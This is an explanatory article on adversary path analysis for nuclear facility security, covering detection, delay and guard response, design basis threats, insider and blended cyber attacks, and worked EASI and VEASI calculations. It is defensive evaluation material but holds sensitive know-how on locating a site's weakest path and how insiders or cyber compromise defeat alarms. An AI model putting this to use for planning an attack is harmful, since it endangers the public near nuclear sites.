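# Adversary path analysis in nuclear physical protection, with insider and cyber assistance

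## What must a nuclear protection system stop, and how is it judged?

Adversary path analysis is a method for estimating whether a nuclear facility could stop an attack in time. An analyst lists, in order, the actions an attacker would have to complete to reach a target, such as a store of plutonium or the equipment that keeps a reactor safe. This list is the adversary path. For each step, the analyst estimates how likely the site is to notice the attacker and how long the step takes, then compares the result with the time guards need to arrive. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, teaches the method in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from an international course it runs.

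Adversary path analysis examines the physical protection system, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that detect, delay and respond to theft or sabotage. The system includes fences, cameras, locks, guards, the staff who watch the alarms, and the rules on who may enter which room.

### Theft and sabotage

Theft means taking nuclear material away from where it belongs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) warns that terrorists or other criminals might use stolen material to build a nuclear explosive, or a device that scatters radioactive material or exposes people to radiation. Sabotage means damaging a facility or a shipment, which in serious cases releases radiation. The attacker does not have to remove any material to do this.

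Sabotage and theft therefore need different paths. A saboteur needs only a way in, because the damage harms people downwind whether or not the saboteur escapes. A thief who reaches the vault still has to get the material out through the site's layers of protection, and guards can stop the theft anywhere along the way. An alarm that comes too late to save a reactor's equipment might come early enough to catch a thief at the gate, so analysts have to work through the two cases separately even when the building is the same.

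Judging a protection system also requires deciding how much harm counts as a successful attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, currently requires plants to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026), would offer the broader objective of preventing any radioactive release above set dose limits, whatever its source. The same rule could then cover new reactor designs that have no conventional core. For theft, the equivalent decision is how much material must go missing, and whether the thief takes it all at once or in small amounts over a long period.

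### Detection, delay and response

Detection happens when a sensor goes off, the alarm reaches someone, and that person judges it genuine. Delay is anything that makes the attacker's task take longer, such as a wall, a locked door or distance. Response means getting enough guards to a place where they can stop the attack.

These functions involve two periods of time. The attacker's begins with the first action on the path and ends when the theft or sabotage is complete. The defenders' begins only when something detects the attacker, and it has to cover relaying and assessing the alarm, calling the guards and getting them into position.

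This is why delay before detection gives the guards no extra time to respond. Suppose a site has a thick wall, and its only sensor is on the inside. Intruders can take as long as they like to get through the wall, because no guards are on their way yet. By the time the alarm sounds, the intruders have passed the hardest obstacle. If the site moves the sensor outside the wall, the guards can travel while the intruders are breaking through. This improves the site's chances of stopping them, perhaps by a lot, without new equipment or staff. A wall ahead of the first sensor may still deter some attackers or force them to bring heavier tools.

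Sandia National Laboratories bases its whole evaluation on timely detection, which means that the alarm must come early enough for the response force to arrive before the attacker finishes. Path models such as EASI, a Sandia calculation for a single path, depend on locating the critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm still leaves enough time.

### Interruption, neutralization and the weakest path

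Analysts distinguish interruption from neutralization because guards who arrive in time can still lose. Interruption means that enough guards confront the attackers before the task is complete to force them to stop and deal with the guards. Neutralization means that the guards then win, and the attackers surrender, flee, or are captured or killed. System effectiveness is the probability that both happen on the same path. A site with excellent sensors but only a few lightly armed guards may interrupt almost every attack and lose most of the fights. Another site may have a strong response force stationed too far away to arrive in time. Both would get a poor rating, but they would need different repairs.

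Evaluators estimate the outcome of a fight separately from delay times, using expert judgment, simple calculations, computer simulations and force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers take on a plant's real guards. The more realistic methods cost more and need more detail than a path contains. A path records which doors and walls the attackers get past and roughly how, while a full scenario adds who does what at each moment, what they carry and how they coordinate. One shortcut derives overall effectiveness from a path model without simulating the attack. Sandia's course slides label it "now-discredited", but the course used it because full simulations were impractical in class.

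In the United States, the NRC has tested guards at power plants through force-on-force inspections since 1991. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the commissioners decided in April to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which plant operators will lead them and NRC staff will observe. The June proposal would also require each member of a guard shift to take part in a full exercise only once every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year.

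The same proposal would remove the requirement that a reactor site have at least ten armed responders, and would let operators rely partly or wholly on police or other outside forces. Relying on them wholly would require the Commission's prior approval. The NRC argues that the standard of performance would stay the same, because plants would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize an attack, but would have more flexibility in how they did so. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the plan would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defenses. In path analysis, much of this dispute depends on how long the police would take to reach each site, and whether enough of them would come, suitably armed and trained, to defeat the attackers.

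A site gets the rating of its worst path, whatever method the evaluator uses to calculate the figures. Sandia compares this to a chain and its weakest link. A careful attacker will choose the route that is hardest to defend, and an average over all routes would hide that route behind the strong ones. Spending money on an already strong side of the site therefore does not improve the rating. The rating also depends on the analyst's list of paths, because a weak route that nobody thought of cannot lower it.

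### Against whom? The design basis threat

A fence that delays a trespasser may barely slow a trained team with explosives, so a protection system can be meaningfully rated only against a specified attacker. The design basis threat is the official description of the attackers, including insiders, that a facility must be able to defeat.

The state is responsible for the threat description. The IAEA advises governments to put one authority in charge of it and to involve the intelligence services, police, armed forces and nuclear regulator. Operators can comment, particularly on cost and safety effects, but the authority makes the final decision. Under the approach the IAEA recommends for the most dangerous material and facilities, the regulator then gives the description to operators, who work out credible attacks on their own sites and design their protection to defeat them.

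A design basis threat starts from a national assessment of who might want to attack nuclear facilities and what they could do. Officials exclude groups that lack the ability, or in some cases the motive. The IAEA warns against excluding a group merely because existing security would defeat it, since an operator might later remove that security on the grounds that the official threat doesn't require it. Officials also shouldn't combine the worst traits of every known group, because the combination has to be one that a real adversary could have. They then adjust the assumed capabilities for policy reasons, which makes the design basis threat partly a forecast and partly a decision about how much protection the country is willing to pay for. Caution about poor intelligence tends to raise the assumed capabilities, and concern about cost tends to lower them.

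The finished document resembles a specification. The IAEA's model form has blanks for the number of attackers, their funding, weapons, explosives and tools, their willingness to kill or die, and whether they would come by air, road, rail, water or underground. Other blanks cover software tools, computing expertise, the ability to tamper with suppliers' products and the kind of insider who might help.

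Governments keep the full details of the threat secret, but the United States publishes an outline, which the NRC has had in its regulations since 1979. The *Purpose and scope* section of the Code of Federal Regulations' rules on physical protection describes one threat for sabotage and another for theft of the kinds of uranium and plutonium most useful for weapons. In nearly identical wording, both describe well-trained attackers, willing to kill or be killed, who may come in one group or several and through more than one entry point. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and knowledgeable help from inside. Separate entries add an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack. The public text does not give the number of attackers.

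Each state must also set a level of attacker capability above which the government, rather than the operator, has the main responsibility for defense. A good rating therefore means that a site should defeat the attackers described in the document, but it gives no assurance against a larger or better-equipped force.

### Insiders

An insider is a person with authorized access who might steal, sabotage or help outsiders to do so. Some insiders take the job to attack later, while others turn after they are hired because of a grievance, money, belief or coercion. Sandia's course includes an insider in every design basis threat and has analysts examine insiders acting alone and with outsiders.

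An insider is dangerous because of some combination of access, authority and knowledge. Duggan and Scharmer's *New Approach for Analyzing the Insider Threat* explains how an analyst should interpret each term. Access covers work areas, process equipment and the protection system itself, and includes temporary and emergency access. Authority may be over colleagues, procedures, equipment or the nuclear material. For knowledge, the analyst should make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that anyone with access knows enough to carry out a malicious act, and should not dismiss a janitor, for example, as unable to operate the reactor.

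An insider does not need all three. The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* gives the example of a manager at headquarters who has little access to the facility but has the authority to issue a counterfeit order sending material somewhere else. A path that begins at the perimeter fence would not include this person.

Analysts also sort insiders by what they are prepared to do. A passive insider only supplies information, such as the location of a target. An active insider takes part, for instance by letting attackers in or disabling alarms. Active insiders may be violent or nonviolent; a nonviolent insider might open a door but would not fight anyone. Different kinds of help change different parts of the estimate. Information may let outsiders choose a better path even when all the defenses still work. An unlocked door removes delay, a disabled alarm removes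 detection, and an armed insider may affect whether the guards win.

### Blended attacks

A blended attack uses cyber means to help a physical attack, or physical means to help a cyber one. The IAEA gives the example of armed intruders who enter with electronically falsified access credentials, intending to steal material or commit sabotage. The computer attack may cause a checkpoint to register an ordinary arrival when it should stop the intruders and raise an alarm, though it does not itself remove material or damage the plant.

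Suppose three teams had each reviewed that site competently. The team testing the guards began its exercise with a working alarm, and the guards arrived and won. The team reviewing staff found no employee who could carry material out unnoticed. The computer specialists considered what a hacker could achieve and may have been reassured, because the IAEA judges that a cyber-attack alone is very unlikely to be enough to remove nuclear material. All three findings could be correct and the intruders with the false credentials would still get in. The guards' success depended on an alarm that the cyber-attack has now prevented, and nobody was assigned to check the findings against each other.

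The IAEA's *Computer Security for Nuclear Security* points out that an insider may carry out or assist a cyber attack, knowingly or not, and that the compromise may be one step in a sequence that also includes physical entry. Duggan and Scharmer therefore tell analysts to list the central alarm station, where staff receive and assess alarms, as a target alongside the nuclear material. The US Code of Federal Regulations states that a vehicle bomb "may be coordinated with an external assault", but its entry for a cyber attack has no such phrase. The IAEA, by contrast, advises that the attack scenarios operators plan against should include collusion between insiders and outsiders, and combined physical and cyber attacks.

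## How do path models estimate whether guards arrive in time?

To estimate how much an insider or a hacker would weaken a site, an analyst first needs a baseline for how well the site performs without them. Path models provide this baseline as the probability of interruption, P_I. An analyst can calculate P_I for a single path by hand, but finding the path with the lowest P_I is harder because even a small site has dozens of paths.

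### From simulations to a pocket calculator

Sandia began modeling attacks on nuclear sites in 1974, starting with simulations. Two early programs, one for outsiders and one for insiders, simulated an attack many times with random variation, including a rough version of the fight between attackers and guards. *Safeguards Methodology Development History* (Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, 1979) reports that each simulation covered one target and one route, and took so much computer time that nobody could run every route through a plant. Critics also wanted more realistic tactics, which would not have made the programs faster. So Sandia wrote richer simulations for studying individual attacks, and quick formulas for comparing all the routes through a site.

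EASI, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, is one of the quick formulas. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented it as a method for hand-held programmable calculators. The first program ran on a Texas Instruments SR-52, and *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67* (1977) supplied versions for Hewlett-Packard machines. With these programs, a user who wanted to see the effect of a better sensor had to re-enter every number. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) presented versions that stored the inputs, for up to 25 tasks on the Texas Instruments model and 22 on the Hewlett-Packard, so an analyst could change one number and rerun the path.

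In *Research Information Letter No. 23*, Levine (1979) sent the NRC's safeguards office a version of EASI that drew graphs, and recommended it as a supplementary aid for writing regulations and evaluating sites. By then Argonne National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River, and several engineering firms and power utilities had applied EASI. Levine also repeated the calculator manual's warning that, because the method is so simple, users are responsible for supplying realistic inputs.

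### The EASI formula

An alarm is useful only if it reaches the guards. EASI therefore multiplies the probability of detection, P_D, by the probability that the site succeeds in communicating the alarm to the response force, P_C. The product is the probability of an alarm:

P_A = P_D × P_C

A camera with a 0.3 chance of catching an intruder, at a site where 90% of alarms get through, has a P_A of 0.27.

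The guards then have to win a race. Call the time the attackers still need when the sensor goes off t_a, and the guards' response time t_r. The guards interrupt the attack if t_a − t_r is greater than zero. Nobody can know either time exactly, so EASI treats both as normally distributed, meaning that possible values form a bell curve around an average. It also assumes that the two times are independent: a slow day for the attackers says nothing about the guards. The difference between the times then follows a bell curve too, with this mean and variance:

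μ = mean of t_a − mean of t_r

σ² = variance of t_a + variance of t_r

The attackers' remaining time, t_a, is the sum of the times for the tasks they have left, such as breaking a door or crossing a corridor. The analyst adds the mean times of these tasks to get the mean of t_a, and adds their variances to get its variance. The individual task times don't strictly have to follow a bell curve, because the sum of many independent random times tends toward one.

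The chance that the guards arrive in time, given an alarm, is the share of the bell curve that lies above zero. It depends only on μ/σ, which is the guards' average margin measured in standard deviations. Working out that share exactly requires an integral, so EASI uses a close approximation that suits a calculator:

P_R = e^(1.7μ/σ) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

P_R is 0.5 if the guards and the attackers would, on average, finish at the same time. A margin of one standard deviation in the guards' favor raises it to about 0.85, and two standard deviations raise it to about 0.97. The same margins in the attackers' favor lower it to about 0.15 and 0.03.

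With a single sensor, P_I is P_A × P_R. With several, each later sensor matters only if all the earlier ones failed to raise an alarm, so EASI adds the terms up like this:

P_I = P_A1 × P_R1 + (1 − P_A1) × P_A2 × P_R2 + (1 − P_A1) × (1 − P_A2) × P_A3 × P_R3 + …

In the formula, once one alarm has reached the guards, further alarms do not make them arrive sooner. The formula also treats each sensor's chance of getting its message through as independent of the others, which would overstate the chance that an alarm reaches the guards if a single broken radio could block them all.

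P_I does not include neutralization, so Bennett and Sasser assume that the guards who arrive are at least strong enough to delay the attackers until reinforcements come. They leave the size of that force to be determined by other methods.

### A saboteur with seven tasks

The manual works through an invented sabotage attack. An intruder takes 2 minutes on average to get through the boundary fence and another 2 to cross open ground to a building. Breaking through a locked outer door takes 3 minutes, walking along a corridor takes half a minute, and breaking through a locked inner door takes 3 more. Reaching the target equipment takes another six seconds.

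A camera covers the open ground. EASI allows detection only at the start of a task, so Bennett and Sasser split the crossing into two one-minute tasks and put the camera between them, making seven tasks in total. Each door has a sensor that goes off when the door opens, after the intruder has spent three minutes on it. The guards take 4 minutes to respond, with a standard deviation of 0.16 minutes, and P_C is 0.9.

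| Sensor | P_D | Average time left (minutes) | Chance guards arrive in time after an alarm | Contribution to P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.30 | 7.6 | Over 0.999 | 0.270 |
| Outer door | 0.97 | 3.6 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| Inner door | 0.97 | 0.1 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

For example, in the outer-door row, the guards need 4 minutes and have 3.6, so μ is −0.4. The variances of the corridor, the inner door, the last few steps and the guards' response add up to 0.126, so σ is about 0.355. This puts μ 1.13 standard deviations below zero, which gives a P_R of 0.128. Multiplying by the door's alarm probability of 0.873 gives 0.112. This term applies only in the 73% of cases where the camera has raised no alarm, which reduces it to 0.082.

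The total probability of interrupting the saboteur is 0.352, or roughly one in three, and most of it comes from the poor camera. The two excellent door sensors almost always detect the intruder, but too late. At the inner door, the guards have six seconds left and need four minutes to arrive.

Better door sensors would therefore be a waste of money here. If the outer-door sensor never missed, P_I would rise only from 0.352 to 0.354. But increasing the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise P_I to 0.751, because the camera is the only sensor that gives the guards enough time to respond.

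The manual also includes a case in which the guards respond in 2 minutes instead of 4. With the same poor camera, P_I rises to 0.907. The saboteur still has 3.6 minutes of work left when the outer door opens, so an alarm from the 0.97 sensor now gives the guards enough time to arrive. The inner-door sensor remains useless because six seconds is also too short for a two-minute response.

The same formula can be used to test changes that aren't in the manual. Suppose the guards still take 4 minutes, but the outer-door sensor goes off when the intruder starts on the door, three minutes earlier. P_I again comes to 0.907, the same as if the site had halved its response time. Suppose instead that the site can afford to add one minute of delay at a single barrier. At the fence, the extra minute doesn't change P_I, because there is no sensor before the fence. At the outer door, it barely changes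 P_I, because guards alerted by the camera already have plenty of time and the door's own sensor goes off only once the door is open. At the inner door, it raises P_I to about 0.87.

Bennett and Sasser built a way to spot this into the calculator program. It works backward from the target and shows, at each sensor, what P_I would be if there were no earlier sensors. For the saboteur, it shows practically zero, then 0.112, then 0.352. The increases show roughly how much each sensor adds to P_I.

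Their other example is a theft, in which the intruder also has to carry nuclear material out past the fence. Response again takes 4 minutes on average, though with a wider spread, and P_I is 0.910. Most of the improvement comes from the outer door. Its sensor, at 0.95, is slightly worse than the one in the sabotage example, but the thief still has 9.2 minutes of work left when it goes off. A detector that checks for nuclear material on the way out has a P_D of 0.65 and adds almost nothing to P_I, because the thief is only a minute and a half from escape when he reaches it.

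### VEASI and the critical detection point

Sandia National Laboratories uses a version called VEASI, or Very-simplified EASI, in its training course. It drops EASI's bell curves and communication term. Each task takes a fixed time, and the response time is a planning figure that the guards should be able to meet reliably, so it is normally longer than their average. The model therefore treats detection at each sensor as either early enough for the guards to respond in time or too late.

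The analyst starts at the target and works outward, adding up delays until the total exceeds the response time. The first sensor reached at or beyond that point is the critical detection point. Only the sensors from the start of the path up to and including this one count, and P_I is the chance that at least one of them detects the attackers:

P_I = 1 − (1 − P_D1) × (1 − P_D2) × … × (1 − P_Dk)

where sensor k is the one at the critical detection point.

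The course applies the rule to an attacker who wants to destroy a pump. In this example, detection comes at the end of each delay, and the guards take 120 seconds to respond.

| Task | Delay (seconds) | P_D | Time left after detection (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrate fence | 6 | 0.1 | 308 |
| Penetrate outer door | 84 | 0.6 | 224 |
| Penetrate wall | 120 | 0.7 | 104 |
| Penetrate inner door | 84 | 0.9 | 20 |
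| Destroy pump | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

Someone who hears the attackers at the wall gives the guards 104 seconds, which is 16 too few. The outer door gives them 224. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point, and only the fence and the outer door count:

P_I = 1 − (0.9 × 0.4) = 0.64

This site would look safe if judged only by total delay or total detection. The whole attack takes 314 seconds, far longer than the guards need, and the site is certain to detect it eventually, at the latest when the pump stops working. Sandia National Laboratories discusses both measures and rejects each because it does not account for the other. In the pump example, the attackers have a 36% chance of getting past the outer door undetected, and any detection after that comes too late for the guards to arrive in time.

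Because VEASI uses a hard cutoff, its results change in jumps. P_I for the pump is 0.892 at response times of 60, 80 and 100 seconds, because detection at the wall still counts, but 0.64 at 120 and 140 seconds. In another of the course's examples, the only early sensor is on a building door, and P_I drops from 0.6 for response times of up to 6 minutes to zero for 7 minutes. Adding a fence sensor with a P_D of 0.9 raises these values to 0.96 and 0.90.

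EASI would smooth out these jumps. In the 1978 sabotage example, the outer door's sensor added to EASI's P_I because the guards might be quicker than usual or the saboteur slower. With a hard cutoff at 4 minutes, that sensor would add nothing, and P_I would be 0.27 instead of 0.352. But VEASI can also give a higher estimate than EASI. When guards have only a few seconds to spare, VEASI treats their timely arrival as certain, while EASI would put the probability not much above 50%.

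The course shows how a site might improve on 0.64 by making three changes to the pump example at once. It cuts the response time from 120 seconds to 40, lengthens the work at the pump from 20 seconds to 50, and raises the probability of detection at the outer door from 0.6 to 0.9. The attackers now have 50 seconds of work left when they get through the inner door, and the guards need 40. The inner door becomes the critical detection point, so four sensors count toward P_I instead of two, and P_I rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1), or 0.9973.

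Sandia National Laboratories remarks that a site would probably not need all three. Applying its rule to each change separately shows why.

| Change | Critical detection point | P_I |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outer door | 0.640 |
| Response cut to 40 seconds | Wall | 0.892 |
| Pump delay raised to 50 seconds | Wall | 0.892 |
| Outer-door detection raised to 0.9 | Outer door | 0.910 |
| All three | Inner door | 0.997 |

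Adding 30 seconds of delay at the pump raises P_I exactly as much as getting the guards there 80 seconds sooner. Either change alone lets the guards arrive in time after detection at the wall, but not after detection at the inner door. A site choosing between a sturdier enclosure for the pump and a second guard post might find the enclosure much cheaper. Any two of the changes together bring P_I to at least 0.973. The model doesn't determine whether that is high enough, and the course leaves the required level to the authorities.

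### Drawing every path

These results each describe one chosen path, but a site's rating depends on its weakest path, so the analyst needs a way to list the others. Analysts usually use an adversary sequence diagram, a chart of the areas and protection layers between the outside world and a target. Key, Darby and Simpkins (1986), in *SEAPATH, a Microcomputer Code for Evaluating Physical Security Effectiveness*, credit Sandia with the idea, and Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978) includes an early example.

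To build a path model, the analyst divides the site into nested areas. The training course's sample facility has a fenced outer zone called the limited area, then a protected area, a controlled building, a controlled room and an enclosure around the target. A protection layer separates each pair of neighboring areas, and the analyst lists every way through it. The outermost layer has a gate and a fence. The next has an entrance for people, an entrance for vehicles and a double fence with sensors. The building has a west door, an east door and outer walls, and the room and the enclosure each have a door and a wall. The analyst lists the target last, here a vault in the floor, with any detection and delay it provides.

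Multiplying the choices at each layer gives 72 ways in. The analyst can then simplify the diagram by giving the east and west doors one entry, since they have the same locks and sensors. This reduces the number to 48. The analyst can also leave out a layer that provides hardly any security. Some gates may be closer to the building than others, but the analyst uses an average or minimum distance for all of them.

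The protection layers in a real building don't always sit one inside another. If the target enclosure shares a wall with the main part of the building, an attacker could go through that wall and never enter the controlled room. The analyst adds this route as a "jump", a line that skips a layer, because the model would otherwise omit what may be the best way in.

For theft, every way in can combine with every way out, which squares the number of paths from 48 to 2,304. A site can avoid some of this analysis by aiming to stop thieves before they reach the material, which analysts call denial. The alternative, containment, is to stop them before they leave the site. Denial prevents sabotage as well as theft but usually costs more.

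Each element also needs detection and delay values, which depend on what the attackers do there. The course distinguishes force, stealth and deceit. In a variant of the pump example, the attackers use a stolen credential at the outer door instead of breaking it down. They get through in 20 seconds instead of 84, but the assumed chance of detection rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and P_I rises from 0.64 to 0.91. With these numbers, the attackers would do better to break the door. At a site with careless badge checks, the stolen credential could work better, so the analyst has to include both tactics.

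### Searching for the weakest path

Multipath tools assume that the attackers know the site's defenses and the guards' response time, and make the best use of that knowledge. The attackers' best plan is to minimize their chance of detection until the critical detection point, however long that takes, and then to move as fast as possible, even if that makes them easier to detect. Sandia Laboratories worked this out in the 1970s and called the result a limiting sequence.

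The plan also makes the computation easier. For each door or wall, the program needs only the lowest chance of detection and the shortest delay. These may come from different methods, since the quietest way over a fence may not be the quickest. This doesn't matter because the program uses only the detection figure for elements up to the critical detection point and only the delay figure for those after it.

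The obvious way to find the weakest path is to calculate P_I for every path, as SAVI, a program for personal computers, did. According to the paper *SAVI*, the program came with a database of sensor and barrier performance, more than 200 Department of Energy security analysts learned to use it, and it became the department's standard tool for assessing outside attackers. It analyzed sabotage quickly, but theft squares the number of paths, so a theft analysis could run for hours or days, which left analysts little chance to test upgrades.

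Snell and Bingham (1989), in *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm*, describe how the replacement program, Outsider, avoided most of that work. For sabotage, it treats the diagram as a map and looks for the "shortest" route, meaning the most vulnerable one. It starts at the target and moves outward one area at a time, recording the attackers' best way onward to the target from each area, so it doesn't have to trace every complete route separately. When it reaches the outside, these records give the most vulnerable path.

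Theft is harder to model because the route in affects the route out. Thieves who have blasted through a wall don't have to do it again when they leave. Outsider therefore builds routes into the site piece by piece, always extending the unfinished route that looks most vulnerable so far. Once it has a complete route in, it finds the thieves' best routes out, given the damage already done. It stops when no unfinished route could be more vulnerable than the complete ones it has found.

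Snell and Bingham compared two programs, SAVI and Outsider, on a diagram designed to be as hard as possible for the new method, with about 6.7 million combinations of route and tactics. SAVI took 25.5 hours to find the ten weakest paths for each of ten response times, and Outsider took 246 seconds on the same computer. For a small facility, SAVI took 57 seconds and Outsider took 8 seconds.

Both kinds of model are still used for teaching or analysis. EASI moved to the IBM PC, and Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* advises that a complex site also needs a program that searches for the weakest paths. Sandia's *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, released in 2017, does that search for students. Sandia's current tool for facilities is PathTrace. According to Sandia's *PathTrace*, the user draws walls, doors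 and sensor coverage over a floor plan or aerial image, and the software finds the quickest, stealthiest and most vulnerable paths. These can be three different routes, because the quickest may pass a good sensor early, and the stealthiest may take so long that guards can still arrive in time after a single late alarm.

A search also helps analysts decide what to fix. PANL, the multipath program in the 2007 training course, reports the lowest P_I among all paths that go through a given door or wall, and the lowest among all paths that avoid it. Suppose a site needs a P_I of 0.9, the weakest path through its loading dock has a P_I of 0.5, and the weakest path that avoids the dock has 0.7. Even a perfect dock would leave the site at 0.7, so the site must also improve another element. A slower guard response moves the critical detection point outward and may make a different path the weakest.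 Sandia National Laboratories therefore tells analysts to run the search for a range of response times. It also tells them to be suspicious if every path gets a very high P_I, since the most likely explanation is that somebody entered unrealistic figures for detection and delay.

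## How far can a calculated probability of interruption be trusted?

An analyst calculated the pump example's P_I of 0.64 from estimates, although it looks like a measurement. The calculation relies on assumptions about how sensors, guards and attackers behave. Some of these make a site look safer than it is, and others make it look weaker.

### Errors in the defender's favor

Path models multiply the sensors' chances of missing the attackers, which is correct only if the sensors fail independently. The pump site's P_I of 0.997, after all three improvements, depends on four sensors. But a power failure or a cyberattack on the alarm system could disable several of them at once, or a tired operator could dismiss every alarm. Snell, Rivers and Shull, in *Summary of Analysis Methodology Results of the Nuclear Security Assessment Methodologies*, give a lower limit for such cases. If the individual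 figures are right, the combined chance of detection is at least that of the best single sensor, here 0.9. The attackers' chance of getting through unnoticed could therefore range from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 10.

Assuming independence can also make the estimate too low. If a site pairs two sensors because each tends to catch what the other misses, the pair will detect more than the formula predicts.

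Delay times are also uncertain, and Sandia National Laboratories acknowledges that analysts typically lack the data to know how a delay varies. VEASI's hard cutoff can therefore overstate P_I. It gives the original pump site a P_I of 0.892 when guards take 100 seconds, but if guards with a calculated margin of only four seconds arrive in time in half of cases, P_I is about 0.77.

EASI allows for variation in the attackers' task times but assumes that the times vary independently. A well-trained team may be quicker than expected at every task. Suppose the attackers have four tasks left, each with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the guards have an average margin of 100 seconds. If the task times vary independently, the guards arrive in time about 95% of the time. If the attackers are instead fast at all four tasks or slow at all four, this falls to about 80%.

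Choosing a single response time also means deciding how many guards are enough. At one of the course's hypothetical facilities, two guards are already in place, a third arrives after 30 seconds and a fourth after 60. Five more arrive after three minutes, and four police officers after half an hour. With these arrival times, the original pump example has a P_I of 0.892 if four guards are enough, 0.64 if the site needs nine, and zero if it also needs the police.

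The assumptions about attackers can make the calculated probability too low or too high. It can be too low because the well-informed attackers in multipath tools never make mistakes, while real ones may have bad information, tire, or have a vehicle break down. It can be too high because a path model describes only one team on one planned route. Unless the analyst changes the response time, the model leaves out the effect of a second group slowing the guards down.

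Yadav, Christian and colleagues (2022) argue in *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* that the method is conservative overall and may lead plants to overbuild their defenses. One reason they give is its assumption of statistical independence. This is hard to accept, because the assumption makes defenses look better than they are when sensors tend to fail together. Their objection to the assumption that sabotage succeeds as soon as the attackers finish is stronger, since reactor operators may still have time to prevent core damage, for example with portable pumps and generators. In the most dangerous of four simulated attacks, this equipment reduced the probability of core damage from 0.33 to 0.04.

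The extra time can be considerable. In *The Risk-Informed Activities in the Physical Security Pathway*, McCrory, Osborn and colleagues simulated damage to a cooling-water supply at a hypothetical plant. When the plant lost the supply immediately, the reactor took about 24 minutes to reach the temperature at which they stopped the simulation. When the water drained gradually, it took more than three hours longer. The extra time helps only against sabotage, because restoring cooling can't undo a theft.

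### Replacing single values with ranges

A Monte Carlo simulation can show the uncertainty. It runs the calculation many times, drawing the inputs at random from a range of plausible values, and produces a spread of P_I values instead of one.

In *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, Ozkutuk and Chirayath of Texas A&M University simulated attacks on an invented research institute. Guards took an average of 700 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 30%. The program drew each detection probability from a normal, Poisson or uniform distribution and located the critical detection point separately for each path. The attackers could choose a route at random, rush past the sensors, sneak in without regard for delay, combine rushing and sneaking, or use full knowledge of the site to take the most vulnerable path. The program ran each combination of strategy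 and insider help 100,000 times.

Without an insider, the average P_I under the normal distribution ranged from 0.86 for the random strategy to 0.83 for the most vulnerable path, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07. Changing the shape of the distribution changed these averages by at most 0.01. An insider who removed both detection and delay at part of the most vulnerable path lowered its average to 0.73. At this site, losing those protections therefore affected P_I far more than the choice of distribution did.

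The best-informed strategy gave the lowest average under all three distributions, so the uncertainty did not change which strategy was worst. But Ozkutuk and Chirayath report averages by strategy rather than by route, so their results don't show how often a different route became the weakest in an individual run. The spread would still matter to a regulator who required a P_I of 0.8. An average of 0.83 would look sufficient, but with a standard deviation of 0.06 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, about three runs in ten would fall short.

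Terao and Suzuki of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency modeled the inputs in more detail. In their method, which JAEA (2014) summarizes, a sensor raises an alarm when its signal, including background noise, exceeds a threshold, so the chance of detection depends on the signal's strength and variability. Another distribution represents human error in interpreting and relaying the alarm, and a third represents the guards' arrival. They ran 5,000 trials of a sabotage attack past ten barriers and obtained a distribution of P_I. They followed only one path, so they could not tell whether uncertainty would make another path the weakest.

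*The development of EASI-based multi-path analysis code for nuclear security system* (Andiwijayakusuma, Setiadipura and colleagues, 2022) extends EASI to many paths and adds variability. Such a code can in principle count how often each path is weakest. If one path is weakest in nearly every run, it is the obvious one to repair, but if five paths are weakest about equally often, repairing any one of them will achieve little.

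All of these methods depend on the ranges that analysts supply. Snell and colleagues list performance tests, expert judgment, police and military experience, and insurance data as sources for detection and delay values, and accept manufacturers' specifications as a starting point. If a manufacturer's figure is too optimistic, the results will be too, even if the analyst draws 100,000 values around it.

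### Why Sandia discredited a simple product

System effectiveness, P_E, equals P_I × P_N by definition, provided that P_N is the guards' chance of winning in the cases where they arrive in time. Snell and colleagues still use this formula. The shortcut that Sandia National Laboratories called "now-discredited" multiplied a path's P_I by a P_N taken from a crude computer model of the fight.

The course's model of the fight considers only how many people are on each side, their weapons and when they arrive. An older program, which the course describes as a similar kind of calculation, models both sides as standing in a line and firing at each other, as armies did in the 1700s. The result can also depend on how winning is defined. In the course's simplest example, one guard and one attacker shoot at each other, each with a 50% chance of hitting, and shoot again if both miss. P_N is 67% instead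 of 50% because the course counts both dying as a win for the defense.

Multiplying also causes trouble when the guards' chance of winning depends on which sensor raised the alarm. An early alarm may let them take up good positions, while a later one may bring them into the fight a few at a time. Snell and colleagues therefore give a more exact formula, which adds up the results for each point j where the site might first detect the attackers:

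P_E = sum over all j of (P_FDj × P_Ij × P_Nj)

P_FDj is the chance that the first detection happens at point j. P_Ij is the chance that the guards then arrive in time, and P_Nj is the chance that they then win.

In the original pump example, the chance of first detection is 0.1 at the fence and 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, at the outer door. Suppose the guards win 90% of fights after an alarm at the fence, but only 50% after an alarm at the door. P_E is then 0.09 + 0.27, or 0.36. An analyst who modeled only the fight after the fence alarm would multiply the total probability of interruption, 0.64, by 0.9 and report 0.58.

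### What scenarios and simulations add

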